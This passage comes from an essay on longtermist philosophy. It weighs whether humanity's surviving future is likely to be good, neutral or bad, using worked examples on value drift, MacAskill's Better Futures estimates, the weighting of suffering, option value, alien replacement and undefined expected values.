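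These experiments provide less evidence about whether such a future would be good. Stevenson (2018) explains in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists cite them to show that there is no widespread intuition against the machine. This answers Nozick's objection but does not establish that pleasure is the only good. Philosophers may not be better judges, since *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence that they are not immune to the biases that affect other people's answers.

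Someone who enters the machine can keep human values and still enjoy what seems to be friendship or a difficult sonata. The neutrality argument depends on people changing what they enjoy. Hindriks and Douven also studied two less drastic offers, a pill that provides pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Taking a pill is closer to the small edits in the neutrality argument than entering a machine is, because the person can keep their home, job and friends.

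### How much people expect to change

People may agree to an edit because they underestimate how much they will change anyway. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little. This is the end-of-history illusion that Tomasik mentions.

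If the illusion is real, people will be poor judges of where a series of edits leads. A woman of 30 who expects to have much the same values at 40 may see no danger in making them permanent, or in a small edit that she assumes will be her last.

The method leaves room for doubt, however, because it compares the predictions of people aged 30 with the memories of a different group aged 40, who grew up at a different time. Memories of past values can also be wrong. Someone who likes to think she has matured may exaggerate how selfish she used to be.

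A person can also know that she will change without knowing how. Suppose everyone rates the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, and over ten years each rating will either rise or fall by one point, with equal probability. A person who now gives it a 5 will give it a 4 or a 6, so her best single estimate is still 5. If researchers compare her present rating with her predicted one, she seems to expect no change. People looking back will correctly report a change of one point, so the gap between predicted and reported change looks like an illusion even though nobody has made a mistake.

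This matters for drift because random changes can add up to a large shift in values even when "no change" is the best estimate at every step. Asking people how *much* they expect to change, in any direction, avoids the problem, but the answers are harder to compare with measured changes.

People also accept some changes to their values that involve no technology. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) discusses experiences such as becoming a parent or living in an unfamiliar culture, which can transform what someone cares about in ways they can't fully foresee. Most people have at least one such experience and don't seem to make a special effort to avoid it. Someone who refuses an empathy pill may still have a child, knowing that it will change her. She may object more to taking a shortcut, or to a change that doesn't come from how she lives, than to having different values.

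### One choice and a thousand choices

All the evidence about pills, implants and machines comes from hypothetical offers. About 71% of the Americans in Immordino's survey had never heard of enhancement technologies or knew little about them, and their answers might change once their friends had used one. Many participants in the other studies were students or people who take surveys online. The most important limitation is that each participant considered a single decision using their present values, whereas in a long series of edits, each later decision is made by someone the earlier edits have already changed.

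Reluctance could slow such a series without changing where it leads. Suppose each generation considers 100 small edits that would make people kinder and 100 that would make them less kind but more productive. If they accept 50 of the first set and 60 of the second, they move ten steps away from kindness. More reluctant people might accept only a fifth as many of each, 10 and 12. They would move two steps away from kindness per generation and take five generations to move ten.

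Reluctance affects the direction of change only if it is stronger for harmful edits than for helpful ones. If people still accepted 50 edits towards kindness but only 12 away from it, they would become kinder. People's rejection of the kindness pill is no evidence of this pattern, since the pill was a helpful edit. It doesn't rule the pattern out either, because nobody offered them a pill that would make them less kind, which they might have refused even more firmly.

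People's reluctance to change themselves would help more if they refused to change a few central traits at all, since those traits would then act like the fixed component in the random-walk model. But later generations would have to share this reluctance, and edits that made people more impulsive could weaken it.

Competition could also remove people who refuse enhancement. Immordino and colleagues came closest to testing competitive pressure when they asked people who had declined better memory and concentration whether a pay rise would change their minds. They could ask for anything up to double their salary, but about a third of everyone in these scenarios refused whatever the amount. However, refusing meant losing only an imaginary bonus. If refusers started with 33% of all wealth and everyone else had the 1% yearly growth advantage from the selection example, the refusers' share would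 fall below 1% in about 390 years, even if none of them changed their minds.

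## Numerical estimates of the future's value

Anyone choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future has to assume something about how good the future will be. Some writers have estimated this numerically. Nobody can measure the value of the far future, so they base their estimates on judgements about morality, history and technology, and small differences in those judgements can change the estimates greatly.

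### A tenth of the best

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, and the value of the future if we survive below 10% of the best feasible one. He uses the round figures of 80% and 10% to compare the gains from ensuring survival with those from improving the future if we survive. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much.

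If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the value given survival, the comparison is:

loss from poor futures / loss from not surviving = *S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Ratio of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The top three rows are MacAskill's. The others show that his conclusion weakens or reverses for someone who thinks we will probably die out or expects surviving futures to be fairly close to the best.

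Nobody could solve either problem completely, so the ratio isn't enough to decide what to work on. MacAskill points out that raising value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. But he doesn't know how hard that would be, and regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He cites surveys and forecasts of catastrophic risk for the chance of survival, but his 10% figure for value given survival rests on philosophical argument.

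MacAskill's claim and the neutrality argument both describe a future that loses most of its possible value, but they are quite different because a future worth 10% of the best is still good.

The two claims also divide the possible futures differently. MacAskill counts any near-total loss of value this century as a failure to survive, even if somebody is still around. Suppose half of his 20% chance of failing to survive is extinction and the other half is a takeover by machines whose existence has no value. If we count those machines as descendants, the chance of survival rises to 90%, and value given survival falls from 10% to about 8.9% (0.08/0.9). His 10% therefore already excludes some neutral futures. Someone who thinks survival usually leads to a neutral future would have to make one of his two numbers much lower.

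*The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a similar model with a 10% chance of extinction. If we survive, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future, and any other future is 1% as good. Counting a near-best future as 1, value given survival is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The estimate depends mostly on a guess that there is a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future, which contributes about 92% of the value given survival. If that chance were one in a hundred, value given survival would fall to about 0.02.

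### Many ways to fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that few possible futures come near the best. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. They list mistakes such a society could make without anyone complaining. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might fill space with identical lives when variety matters, or use up its resources too fast. It might own digital beings who are content but far worse off than they could have been.

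They suggest that the effects of such mistakes multiply. A future that scores 0.9 on each of ten independent factors keeps only 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35 of its possible value. A single very low score can remove even more. In one of their examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

In one toy model, the future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth 1/2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. So the average future is about 6.5% as good as one at the 99.9th percentile, which is close to MacAskill's figure.

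That result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a wise and careful society would probably do better on most of them than a reckless one. If all five scores always moved together, the average would be 0.17 instead of 0.03. The chance of getting more than half of the maximum would rise from about one in 1,300 to about one in eight.

The toy model can't be used to tell whether the future is good by default, because it multiplies positive numbers and so always gives a positive result. One of its five factors could instead be how the typical mind feels, from −1 (agony) to 1 (bliss). If every value in that range is equally likely, the average future is worth zero, whatever the other factors are. If feelings average 0.2, it is worth 0.0125. The evidence about drift, selection and intention bears on this factor, which the model leaves out.

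### Ceilings on value

The moral theory also affects how narrow the target is. Unbounded theories set no limit on how good a world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible version is roughly linear, so that twice as many galaxies of happy people are about twice as good. They estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value available.

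A society that used all available resources might still use them badly, because some ways of arranging matter may produce far more value than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If minds unlike ours can have much better experiences than we can, a universe full of ordinary happy people would lack most of the value possible under a linear theory.

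On a bounded theory, value approaches a ceiling as a good world gets larger. Whether this makes the theory less demanding than a linear one depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it limits the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, ours adds only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so the theory behaves like a linear one.

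The ceiling could instead limit the *difference* humanity makes. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to this ceiling, and that good and bad things count separately, each with a limit of the same size. A civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> stars could reach the ceiling for good things. But if it devoted one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources, or one star's worth, to bad things, it would lose half its value.

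A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this extreme sensitivity and does make a near-best future easy to reach. Its drawback is that tiny changes can matter too much. If millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of misery, adding one happy solar system makes the whole a mostly great future under this theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe and conclude that, on most plausible theories, only a narrow range of futures is near-best.

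The disagreement greatly affects the arithmetic. In their illustration, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on bounded theories and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Suppose we have an 80% chance of survival and would certainly build this utopia if we survived. On the bounded theories, the loss from poor futures would equal the loss from not surviving. On the unbounded theory, the loss from poor futures would be about 40,000 times the loss from not surviving, even though the future itself is the same.

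Someone unsure which theory is right might average across the theories, but only after putting them on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the following example.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

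A cautious plan has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If the theories are weighted equally, the cautious plan is worth about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Almost all of the −333 comes from the value one theory assigns to the worst future.

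This scale assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same under all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try assuming that the theories' typical stakes across the whole range of outcomes are equal, which makes the two plans nearly equal. Comparing the theories in pairs, based on what they seem to agree about, makes the ambitious plan clearly better. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is right. An average over moral theories can therefore change sign even if the theories and the probabilities assigned to them stay the same.

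### Good futures far from the best

Readers of the series have questioned whether we should measure futures by their distance from the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one commenter accepted that the island is small but doubted that we should steer for it. Moral convergence and trade may both fail to take us there, so we might do better to improve the ship and head for good water nearby. A society could settle into an excellent and stable way of life without coming close to the best.

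On the *Better Futures* scale, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible future's value counts for as much as going from 45% to 55%, with no bonus for reaching the island. Suppose value given survival is now 10%, and a reliable reform would raise it to 15%. A more ambitious project has a 5% chance of producing the best feasible future and otherwise changes nothing. It would raise expected value to 14.5%, slightly less than the reform. With a 10% chance of success, it would raise expected value to 19% and be the better choice. The commenter's advice is sound if great futures are very hard to bring about deliberately and smaller improvements are not.

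Another reader asked Moorhouse whether self-modification and selection should lead us to expect a neutral future. Moorhouse replied that the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are unlikely. He also described several ways someone could still expect a great future. She might trust people's later reflection to find whatever is really valuable, or she might care mainly that her own corner of the universe goes well and that nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. On the second view, she could regard most of the future as worthless and still consider it great overall. He thinks such positions are harder to defend than they look, but not hopeless.

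### Scoring the arguments

Anthis listed considerations and scored each one. Six support a positive expected value, including historical progress, cooperation and the possibility that future people will discover moral facts. Six support a negative one, including historical harms, threats and the possibility that most beings who can suffer will be unable to protect themselves. The other eleven could count either way.

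One of those eleven is where the neutral point between good and bad lies. Anthis imagines an AI that fills the universe with minds whose lives contain a tiny amount of good and a tiny amount of bad, such as boredom. A slight change in the neutral point would turn that universe from good to bad.

Anthis gave each consideration a positive or negative score and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe the results of different ways of combining subjective scores, so they don't mean that the future has a 70% chance of being bad. Anthis warns readers not to take such estimates too seriously. He also considers other people's views in his overall judgement that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive.

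The same scores can produce opposite totals depending on how we combine them. Suppose one argument for a good future scores 10 and three arguments against it score 3 each. Simple addition gives 10 − 9 = 1. If we think large scores are exaggerated and take square roots first, the total is about 3.2 − 5.2 = −2. Which method someone prefers will depend on whether they trust one powerful argument more than many modest ones.

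Anthis's categories also overlap. Factory farming counts as a historical harm, but it can also be evidence that good intentions achieve little or that people's intentions are bad. If it deserves a score of −4 and gets that score in all three categories, it contributes −12. Anthis tries to avoid this by dividing such evidence among the categories in proportion to how well it fits each one.

Jim Buhler thought the categories still made double counting hard to avoid. In February 2023 he drafted a model for weighing the main influences on the future against one another, in which people could enter their own estimates. He later published it without finishing the last part, said he was unhappy with it, and gave no overall figure of his own.

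A model of this kind can reduce double counting by using each estimate for a separate question. For example, Buhler identifies five conditions behind the hope that future people will follow moral facts. A moral truth must exist, and it must be possible to find and recognise it. Future people must then find it, accept it and know how to put it into practice. Someone who is 70% confident in each condition, given the ones before, should be only about 17% confident that all five hold. If the same hope appeared in a list of arguments, they might give it a generous score because each condition sounds likely.

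But the answers to the separate questions may still depend on a shared assumption. Someone who thinks humans are basically decent will probably give optimistic answers about cruelty, cooperation and reflection. Even if a model counts each piece of evidence only once, that general impression can still shape every answer.

### A vote with a disputed question

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). Users voted on whether the next available person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The voters chose to take part and mostly knew the arguments already, so they don't represent people in general, or even everyone who works on these problems.

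They also disagreed about what the question meant. A footnote defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if AI killed every human and carried on without us, this would not count as extinction. One commenter in the *Discussion Thread* ignored the footnote because he found this too far from the ordinary meaning. Others followed it and concluded that most work on AI risk belongs under improving the future.

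As a compromise, an organiser suggested counting a world of digital minds that matter morally as survival and a takeover by unconscious machines as extinction. Another participant objected that people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about what extinction is, and asked how to classify a machine civilisation that contains a small amount of value. The compromise would also remove some neutral futures from the debate by defining them as extinction. A person who expects worthless descendants would then report a high risk of extinction instead of a low value given survival.

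These definitions help explain why estimates of extinction risk differed so much. One participant put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth will die out this century at around 1%, and another put it far below 1%. A third thought the chance of extinction within five years was greater than 50% unless people intervened, and expected many voters to change sides if they shared that estimate.

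Many of those who favoured preventing extinction gave practical reasons. They doubted that anyone could predict how today's reforms would affect the distant future, whereas extinction is permanent. Several thought our successors would be wiser and should decide what a good future looks like. One disliked competing for control of the future, because if utilitarians win 5% more of the universe, everyone else gets 5% less.

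On the other side, some thought that extinction was too unlikely to deserve more attention, or that most people already wanted to prevent it. Others feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, so making survival more likely could do harm. One participant said the far future looks bad on average on our current course. When somebody asked why he didn't try to cause extinction, he answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people.

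Someone who votes for improving the future could expect it to be wonderful but easy to improve, or could expect it to be terrible. Even with an exact count of the votes, we would know little about how many people think value given survival is positive.

### How much suffering counts

Several participants agreed on roughly what might happen but gave suffering much more weight than happiness. Suppose a future contains 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness:

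total value = 90 − 10*w*

With equal weights, the total is 80. If suffering is weighted 4 times as heavily as happiness, the total is 50. At 9 times it is zero, and at 10 times it is −10. In general, the break-even weight is the amount of happiness divided by the amount of suffering.

| Suffering as a share of all good and bad experience | Weight at which the total turns negative |
|---|---|
| 1% | above 99 |
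| 5% | above 19 |
| 10% | above 9 |
| 20% | above 4 |
| 50% | above 1 |

Adding neutral lives to the future, however many, leaves these weights unchanged.

MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. This range includes the break-even weight of 9, so he could judge the 90–10 future either good or bad. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He suspects that increasing the good is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

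He gives suffering extra weight because he is uncertain about morality. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, others give them equal weight, and he knows of no reasonable view that gives suffering less. For example, someone who is 80% confident that the two count equally and 20% confident that suffering counts 20 times as much would give suffering an average weight of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8. This average needs a common scale for the two views, just as the average over bounded and unbounded theories did.

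Other writers go much further. Magnus Vinding, who writes on reducing suffering, has collected arguments for giving priority to preventing the most extreme suffering. On the strongest such views, no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. One voter in the debate believed that reducing suffering is all that matters. This makes any future with suffering worse than an empty universe, even if only a billionth of that future is suffering.

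Classical utilitarians give suffering no extra weight relative to an equal amount of happiness. Anthis also weights them equally, because he thinks neither has a natural unit. Researchers have to decide how much happiness is equal in size to a given pain, and that decision can already include the extra weight. If they rate a migraine at 10 units because people would give up 10 units of pleasure to avoid it, multiplying by 4 would count its badness twice. But if they measure happiness and suffering by the energy a mind uses to produce them, a migraine and a pleasant evening might each come to one unit, and hardly anyone would think the two cancel out.

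## What expected value given survival can and cannot support

The main logical gap in the neutrality argument is that neutral futures bring expected value given survival closer to zero without changing whether it is positive or negative. Similarly, neutral lives do not change the break-even weight of suffering.

### When most futures are neutral

Suppose 90% of surviving futures are worth 0, 6% are worth 100 and 4% are worth −100. The expected value given survival is then 0.06 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 = 2. The table shows how this value changes if the good and bad shares are swapped, or if the neutral share rises while the ratio of good to bad stays the same.

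| Neutral | Worth 100 | Worth −100 | Value given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 2 |
| 90% | 4% | 6% | −2 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2 |

In general, if *n* is the neutral share and *m* is the average value of all the other futures:

value given survival = (1 − *n*) × *m*

This is exactly zero only if *n* is 1, meaning the future is certain to be neutral, or *m* is 0, meaning the good and bad futures cancel out. The neutrality argument gives reasons to think that *n* is high, but not that it is 1, and it has little to do with *m*.

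A small average value can still matter a great deal when the future population is huge. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes, is that 10<sup>24</sup> people will live in the future. On that estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If 999 in every 1,000 futures were neutral and the rest were as good as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the same cut would still be worth 10<sup>13</sup> lives.

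The sign of *m* therefore depends on the exceptions. If drift makes most futures neutral, these may be the futures in which somebody fixed a set of values before they drifted very far. Whether *m* is positive would then depend on who was able to do this and what they cared about, and we could learn almost nothing about it from the typical descendant's values.

The sign of the expected value also depends on how close to zero the "neutral" futures are. To cancel out the good, they would have to average about −2.2 in the first row of the table, but only about −0.2 in the last. A future in which our descendants felt nothing themselves but kept a few suffering animals might easily be as bad as −0.2. So the more confident someone is that the future will be roughly neutral, the more they need to know how far from zero it would be.

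### The worlds that an effort saves

An effort to prevent extinction should get credit only for the difference it makes, which depends mainly on what happens in the worlds that survive because of it. Expected value given survival is an average over all surviving worlds, most of which would have survived anyway, so even a reliable estimate of it would be the wrong figure for judging such an effort.

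Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds. Without a treaty, 80 of them survive, with an average value of 10, and the other 20 are worth 0. The treaty saves one more. If the saved world is as good as the average survivor, the treaty raises expected value by 0.10. If the saved world is worth only 2, the treaty raises expected value by 0.02, a fifth as much, and the average among survivors falls from 10 to 9.90 even though the treaty has done good. If the saved world is worth −3, the treaty has done harm, even though the 81 surviving worlds still average 9.84.

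There is some reason to expect these marginal worlds to be worse than average. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that avoiding extinction often takes coordination, so a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space will probably be good at it. A world that escapes nuclear war only because of one last-minute treaty may be worse at it. This concern applies less to dangers like asteroids, which would hit wise and foolish civilisations alike, so the worlds that survive because someone deflected one should be close to the average. A narrow escape might also frighten people into cooperating better.

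An effort to prevent extinction can also change the worlds that didn't need it. Its full effect is:

gain = (increase in the chance of survival) × (value of the saved worlds − baseline) + (chance of surviving anyway) × (improvement in those worlds)

Suppose the treaty also makes the other 80 worlds better by 0.05 each, because their governments trust each other a little more. The gain is then 0.01 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06, and two thirds of it comes from worlds that would have survived without the treaty.

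Brauner and Grosse-Holz think effects of this kind are large. A pandemic or a war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values or develop dangerous technology in a hurry. By their rough estimate, preventing such catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. This benefit remains even if the worlds that only just survive are worth nothing.

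In his 36-fold comparison, MacAskill also treats every rescued future as average. If rescued futures are worse than average, the comparison overstates the gain from ensuring survival.

### Surviving now and deciding later

Someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because extinction is permanent and survival seems to leave the choice open. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if the future looks terrible to them, they can change course or even let humanity die out. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

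*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, traces this argument to Bostrom and MacAskill. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill suggested in 2014 that humanity could always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, reduce its population.

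An option's value depends partly on who will decide whether to use it. A family unsure whether to sell its house has a reason to wait if it might need the house later, couldn't buy it back, and will know more next year. But waiting is pointless if a relative with terrible judgement will be making the decision by then. According to the thesis excerpt, humanity's survival meets the first three conditions, at least roughly, but it is doubtful that the right people will be deciding.

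To use the option, future people must be able to change course and must want to when the future looks bad. A civilisation with both qualities would be powerful, coordinated and concerned about doing good, so its future would probably be good already. People are least likely to choose well in the futures we have most reason to fear, where they are powerful but unwise, or can't act together.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point with an invented example. They suppose we are split 50–50 between a moral view focused on preventing bad things and a balanced view that also values creating good ones. They also assume that future people are equally likely to be indifferent to our values or to share whichever view we would hold on reflection. The table shows what settling space would be worth in each case.

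| | Indifferent people | People who share our values |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to go |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 when nobody can change course and −1.25 when people can, so the option raises the average by 2.5. If somebody had prevented settlement in all three bad cases, the average would have been 25. Almost all of the possible benefit is lost because indifferent people have no reason to use the option, and the worst outcome stays at −100.

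In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the future's value a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and found an option value of 0.07. That is enough to turn a slightly negative estimate positive, but not a strongly negative one. They also point out that option value isn't a separate kind of value. An estimate that allows for what future people will learn and how they will respond already includes it, so adding it again would count it twice.

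This argument is especially weak for neutral futures, because descendants who had stopped caring about anything we value might be able to change course but would see nothing wrong with the course they were on. The option to change course can also expire. Nobody can call back a fleet that has left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that a civilisation that wanted to stay at home would have to stop every group from leaving. Keeping the choice open therefore requires people to survive and to delay lock-in and irreversible settlement until they have thought about both.

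The thesis excerpt adds that the option could be misused. A small group that could end humanity if the future looked terrible might also do so when it looked wonderful.

### When somebody else would use the same galaxies

If another species or aliens would replace us after extinction, the baseline depends on how good *their* future would be.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who thinks humanity's future in space will be bad, and Chris, who thinks it will be good. They argue that Ana and Chris should both expect strangers to do worse than humans by human standards, because our values probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of human brains.

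Suppose Ana puts our future at −10 and the strangers' future at −12. If nobody would replace us, she should think our survival makes the universe worse by 10. If there is a 50% chance that somebody would, the expected value of our extinction is −6, so our survival makes the universe worse by 4. If replacement is certain, our survival is better than extinction by 2, even though she still expects our future to be terrible.

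Chris values our future at 10. Given a 50% chance that aliens would replace us, our survival is worth 7 to him if their future would be worth 6, and 13 if it would be worth −6. So pessimists about humanity have a clear reason to favour its survival more, while optimists could come to favour it more or less. This argument depends on a guess about aliens, though. Someone who thought humans were unusually cruel for an intelligent species would reach the opposite conclusion about Ana.

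Riché (2025) takes this further in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that other civilisations will eventually take most of the resources humanity could have used, whether or not humanity settles space, and will produce about as much value from those resources as we would. If both claims are true, settling space would make little difference to how much value the universe contains.

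Riché estimates that others would recover at least 84% of the resources. Suppose our future would be worth 10, and other civilisations would produce 90% as much value as we would from the same resources. The baseline is then 10 × 0.84 × 0.9 = 7.56, and extinction loses only 2.44. If they would produce 20% more value than we would, the baseline would be 10.08, and our survival would slightly reduce the total value.

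This neutrality differs from the kind self-modification might produce, because the future could be wonderful and our existence could still hardly matter. The two can also combine to make our survival harmful. If other civilisations would have made something worth 7.56 out of these galaxies, descendants who filled them with nothing of value would leave the universe far worse off than our extinction would. However, aliens can presumably modify themselves too. If drift makes most civilisations' futures neutral, so that ours has an expected value of 2 and theirs are 90% as good, the baseline falls to about 1.5 and our survival is worth about 0.5.

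Riché's 84% reduction also depends on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. Causal decision theory counts only what your action brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what your action indicates about other things, including the choices of people who think as you do. A woman deciding whether to vote would consider only her own ballot under the causal theory, but under the evidential theory she might treat her decision as a sign of what thousands of similar people will do. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of us, with far more of them if it is crowded than if it is nearly empty. Someone who counts the copies' choices will therefore give more weight to the possibility that space is crowded. Riché does not claim the 84% reduction under the causal theory.

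Our estimates of how common aliens are could also be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and we have no evidence about their values. That ignorance may be a reason to give their future and ours similar expected values, but it doesn't show that the two would be alike.

### An average that may not exist

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that there may be no number for value given survival. Everyone else in the dispute so far assumes that there is one, even if we can't find out what it is.

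He starts with a puzzle called the Pasadena game. You toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, you win 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* if *n* is odd and lose that amount if *n* is even.

| Tosses until heads | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column, which goes on forever. If you add the terms from top to bottom, the total approaches 0.69, but if you take two losses after every win, the same terms approach a total of 0.35. The wins alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so you can reach any total by choosing the order. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value, even though every possible prize is finite.

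The Cauchy distribution causes the same trouble without any coins. It looks like an ordinary bell curve centred on zero, but extreme values are much less rare:

probability density of *v* = 1 / (π(1 + *v*<sup>2</sup>))

The values between 100 and 200, between 200 and 400, and between 400 and 800 each add about the same amount (0.22) to the average, because each band is about half as likely as the one before but its values are twice as large. The bands continue without end, so the positive side adds up to infinity and the negative side to minus infinity. The average is therefore undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

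The average of a million values drawn from the curve would be as widely scattered as a single draw, and more draws would not bring it closer to zero. So the two sides do not cancel, even though the curve is symmetric.

#### Why the future might be like this

Wilkinson considers a time so far in the future that we have almost no evidence about what happens after it. He imagines that life has by then spread into separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. Each cluster may die out or start new ones. The expansion of the universe eventually carries the clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others, so life as a whole becomes harder and harder to wipe out.

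In the simplest version, each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one in any period as it is to die, and the average year of life in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad. The total value of the future then depends on the total number of years the clusters last. Very large totals are unlikely, but their probability falls so slowly with size that the expected value doesn't exist, as with the Cauchy distribution.

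Like supporters of the argument from intention, Wilkinson expects future people to create good lives more often than bad ones. This tilts the distribution towards good futures, but the good side adds up to infinity and the bad side to minus infinity, so the expected value is still undefined.

Although the model is probably wrong, even a one-in-a-billion chance that it is right makes the overall expected value undefined, because a billionth of something undefined is still undefined. Wilkinson thinks it would be overconfident to rule the model out completely. For example, there may be a limit to growth, but he doubts that we *know* this.

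Someone who knew of a limit on value, however high, would get a definite average, but the average would depend on the limit. Take a Cauchy distribution with a 60–40 tilt towards good outcomes. If values can range from minus a million to a million, the average is about 1.8. If they can range from minus a trillion to a trillion, it is about 3.5. Moral theories that set both an upper and a lower limit on the value of a world also avoid the problem, because they rule out the extreme outcomes that cause it. Wilkinson's argument is aimed at people who think that every life counts equally, whenever it is lived, and that the value of a world is the sum of the value in the lives it contains.

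#### Possible repairs

An undefined expected value would affect far more than our judgments about extinction. Every option we have includes the same distant future, so we couldn't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects on the future are equally good. Wilkinson finds this absurd and considers several ways to avoid it.

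One option is to become risk-averse by giving extreme outcomes less weight. If we replace every value in the Cauchy distribution with the square root of its size, keeping its sign, each band adds only about 0.7 times as much as the one before, and the total is finite. But this also changes how we judge ordinary gambles. We would now prefer a certain 100 to a coin flip between 0 and 300, although the coin flip is worth 150 on average.

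A less drastic repair, which Wilkinson credits to Mark Colyvan, compares two options by lining up their outcomes from worst to best. Saving the child improves the outcome by the same amount at every point, so it is better. But this method cannot rank options that differ in the probability of extinction, which is the case that matters here. Kenny Easwaran's method values a gamble by the average it would settle to over many repetitions. It fails because the average of these gambles never settles.

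Wilkinson has more success with Invariant Value Theory. You cut off the same small share of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, average what remains, and see what value the average approaches as the cuts shrink. For the Cauchy distribution, the average is always zero. To compare two options, you line up their outcomes as before and apply the cuts to the differences between them. By this method, the value of raising the chance of survival still depends on whether the future is good by default. Raising it does good if the distant future tilts towards good outcomes, does harm if it tilts towards bad ones, and makes no difference if it is evenly balanced.

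Wilkinson's method has the awkward consequence that, if the future tilts towards good, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to any number of people alive today. The method also sometimes violates independence, a widely accepted principle of rational choice. Under independence, if tea is better than coffee, then a 50% chance of tea and otherwise water should be better than a 50% chance of coffee and otherwise water. Cutting equal shares from both ends may also seem arbitrary, but he replies that only equal cuts will always value a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. He accepts that more complicated models of the future might defeat his method too.

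### Not knowing the sign

A more familiar worry is that the expected value exists but we know too little to say whether it is positive. *Axiological Cluelessness* describes a strong form of this problem, in which we are totally ignorant and good and bad futures therefore cancel out. In the weak form, we know a little, but so little that we should allow for our ignorance when making decisions.

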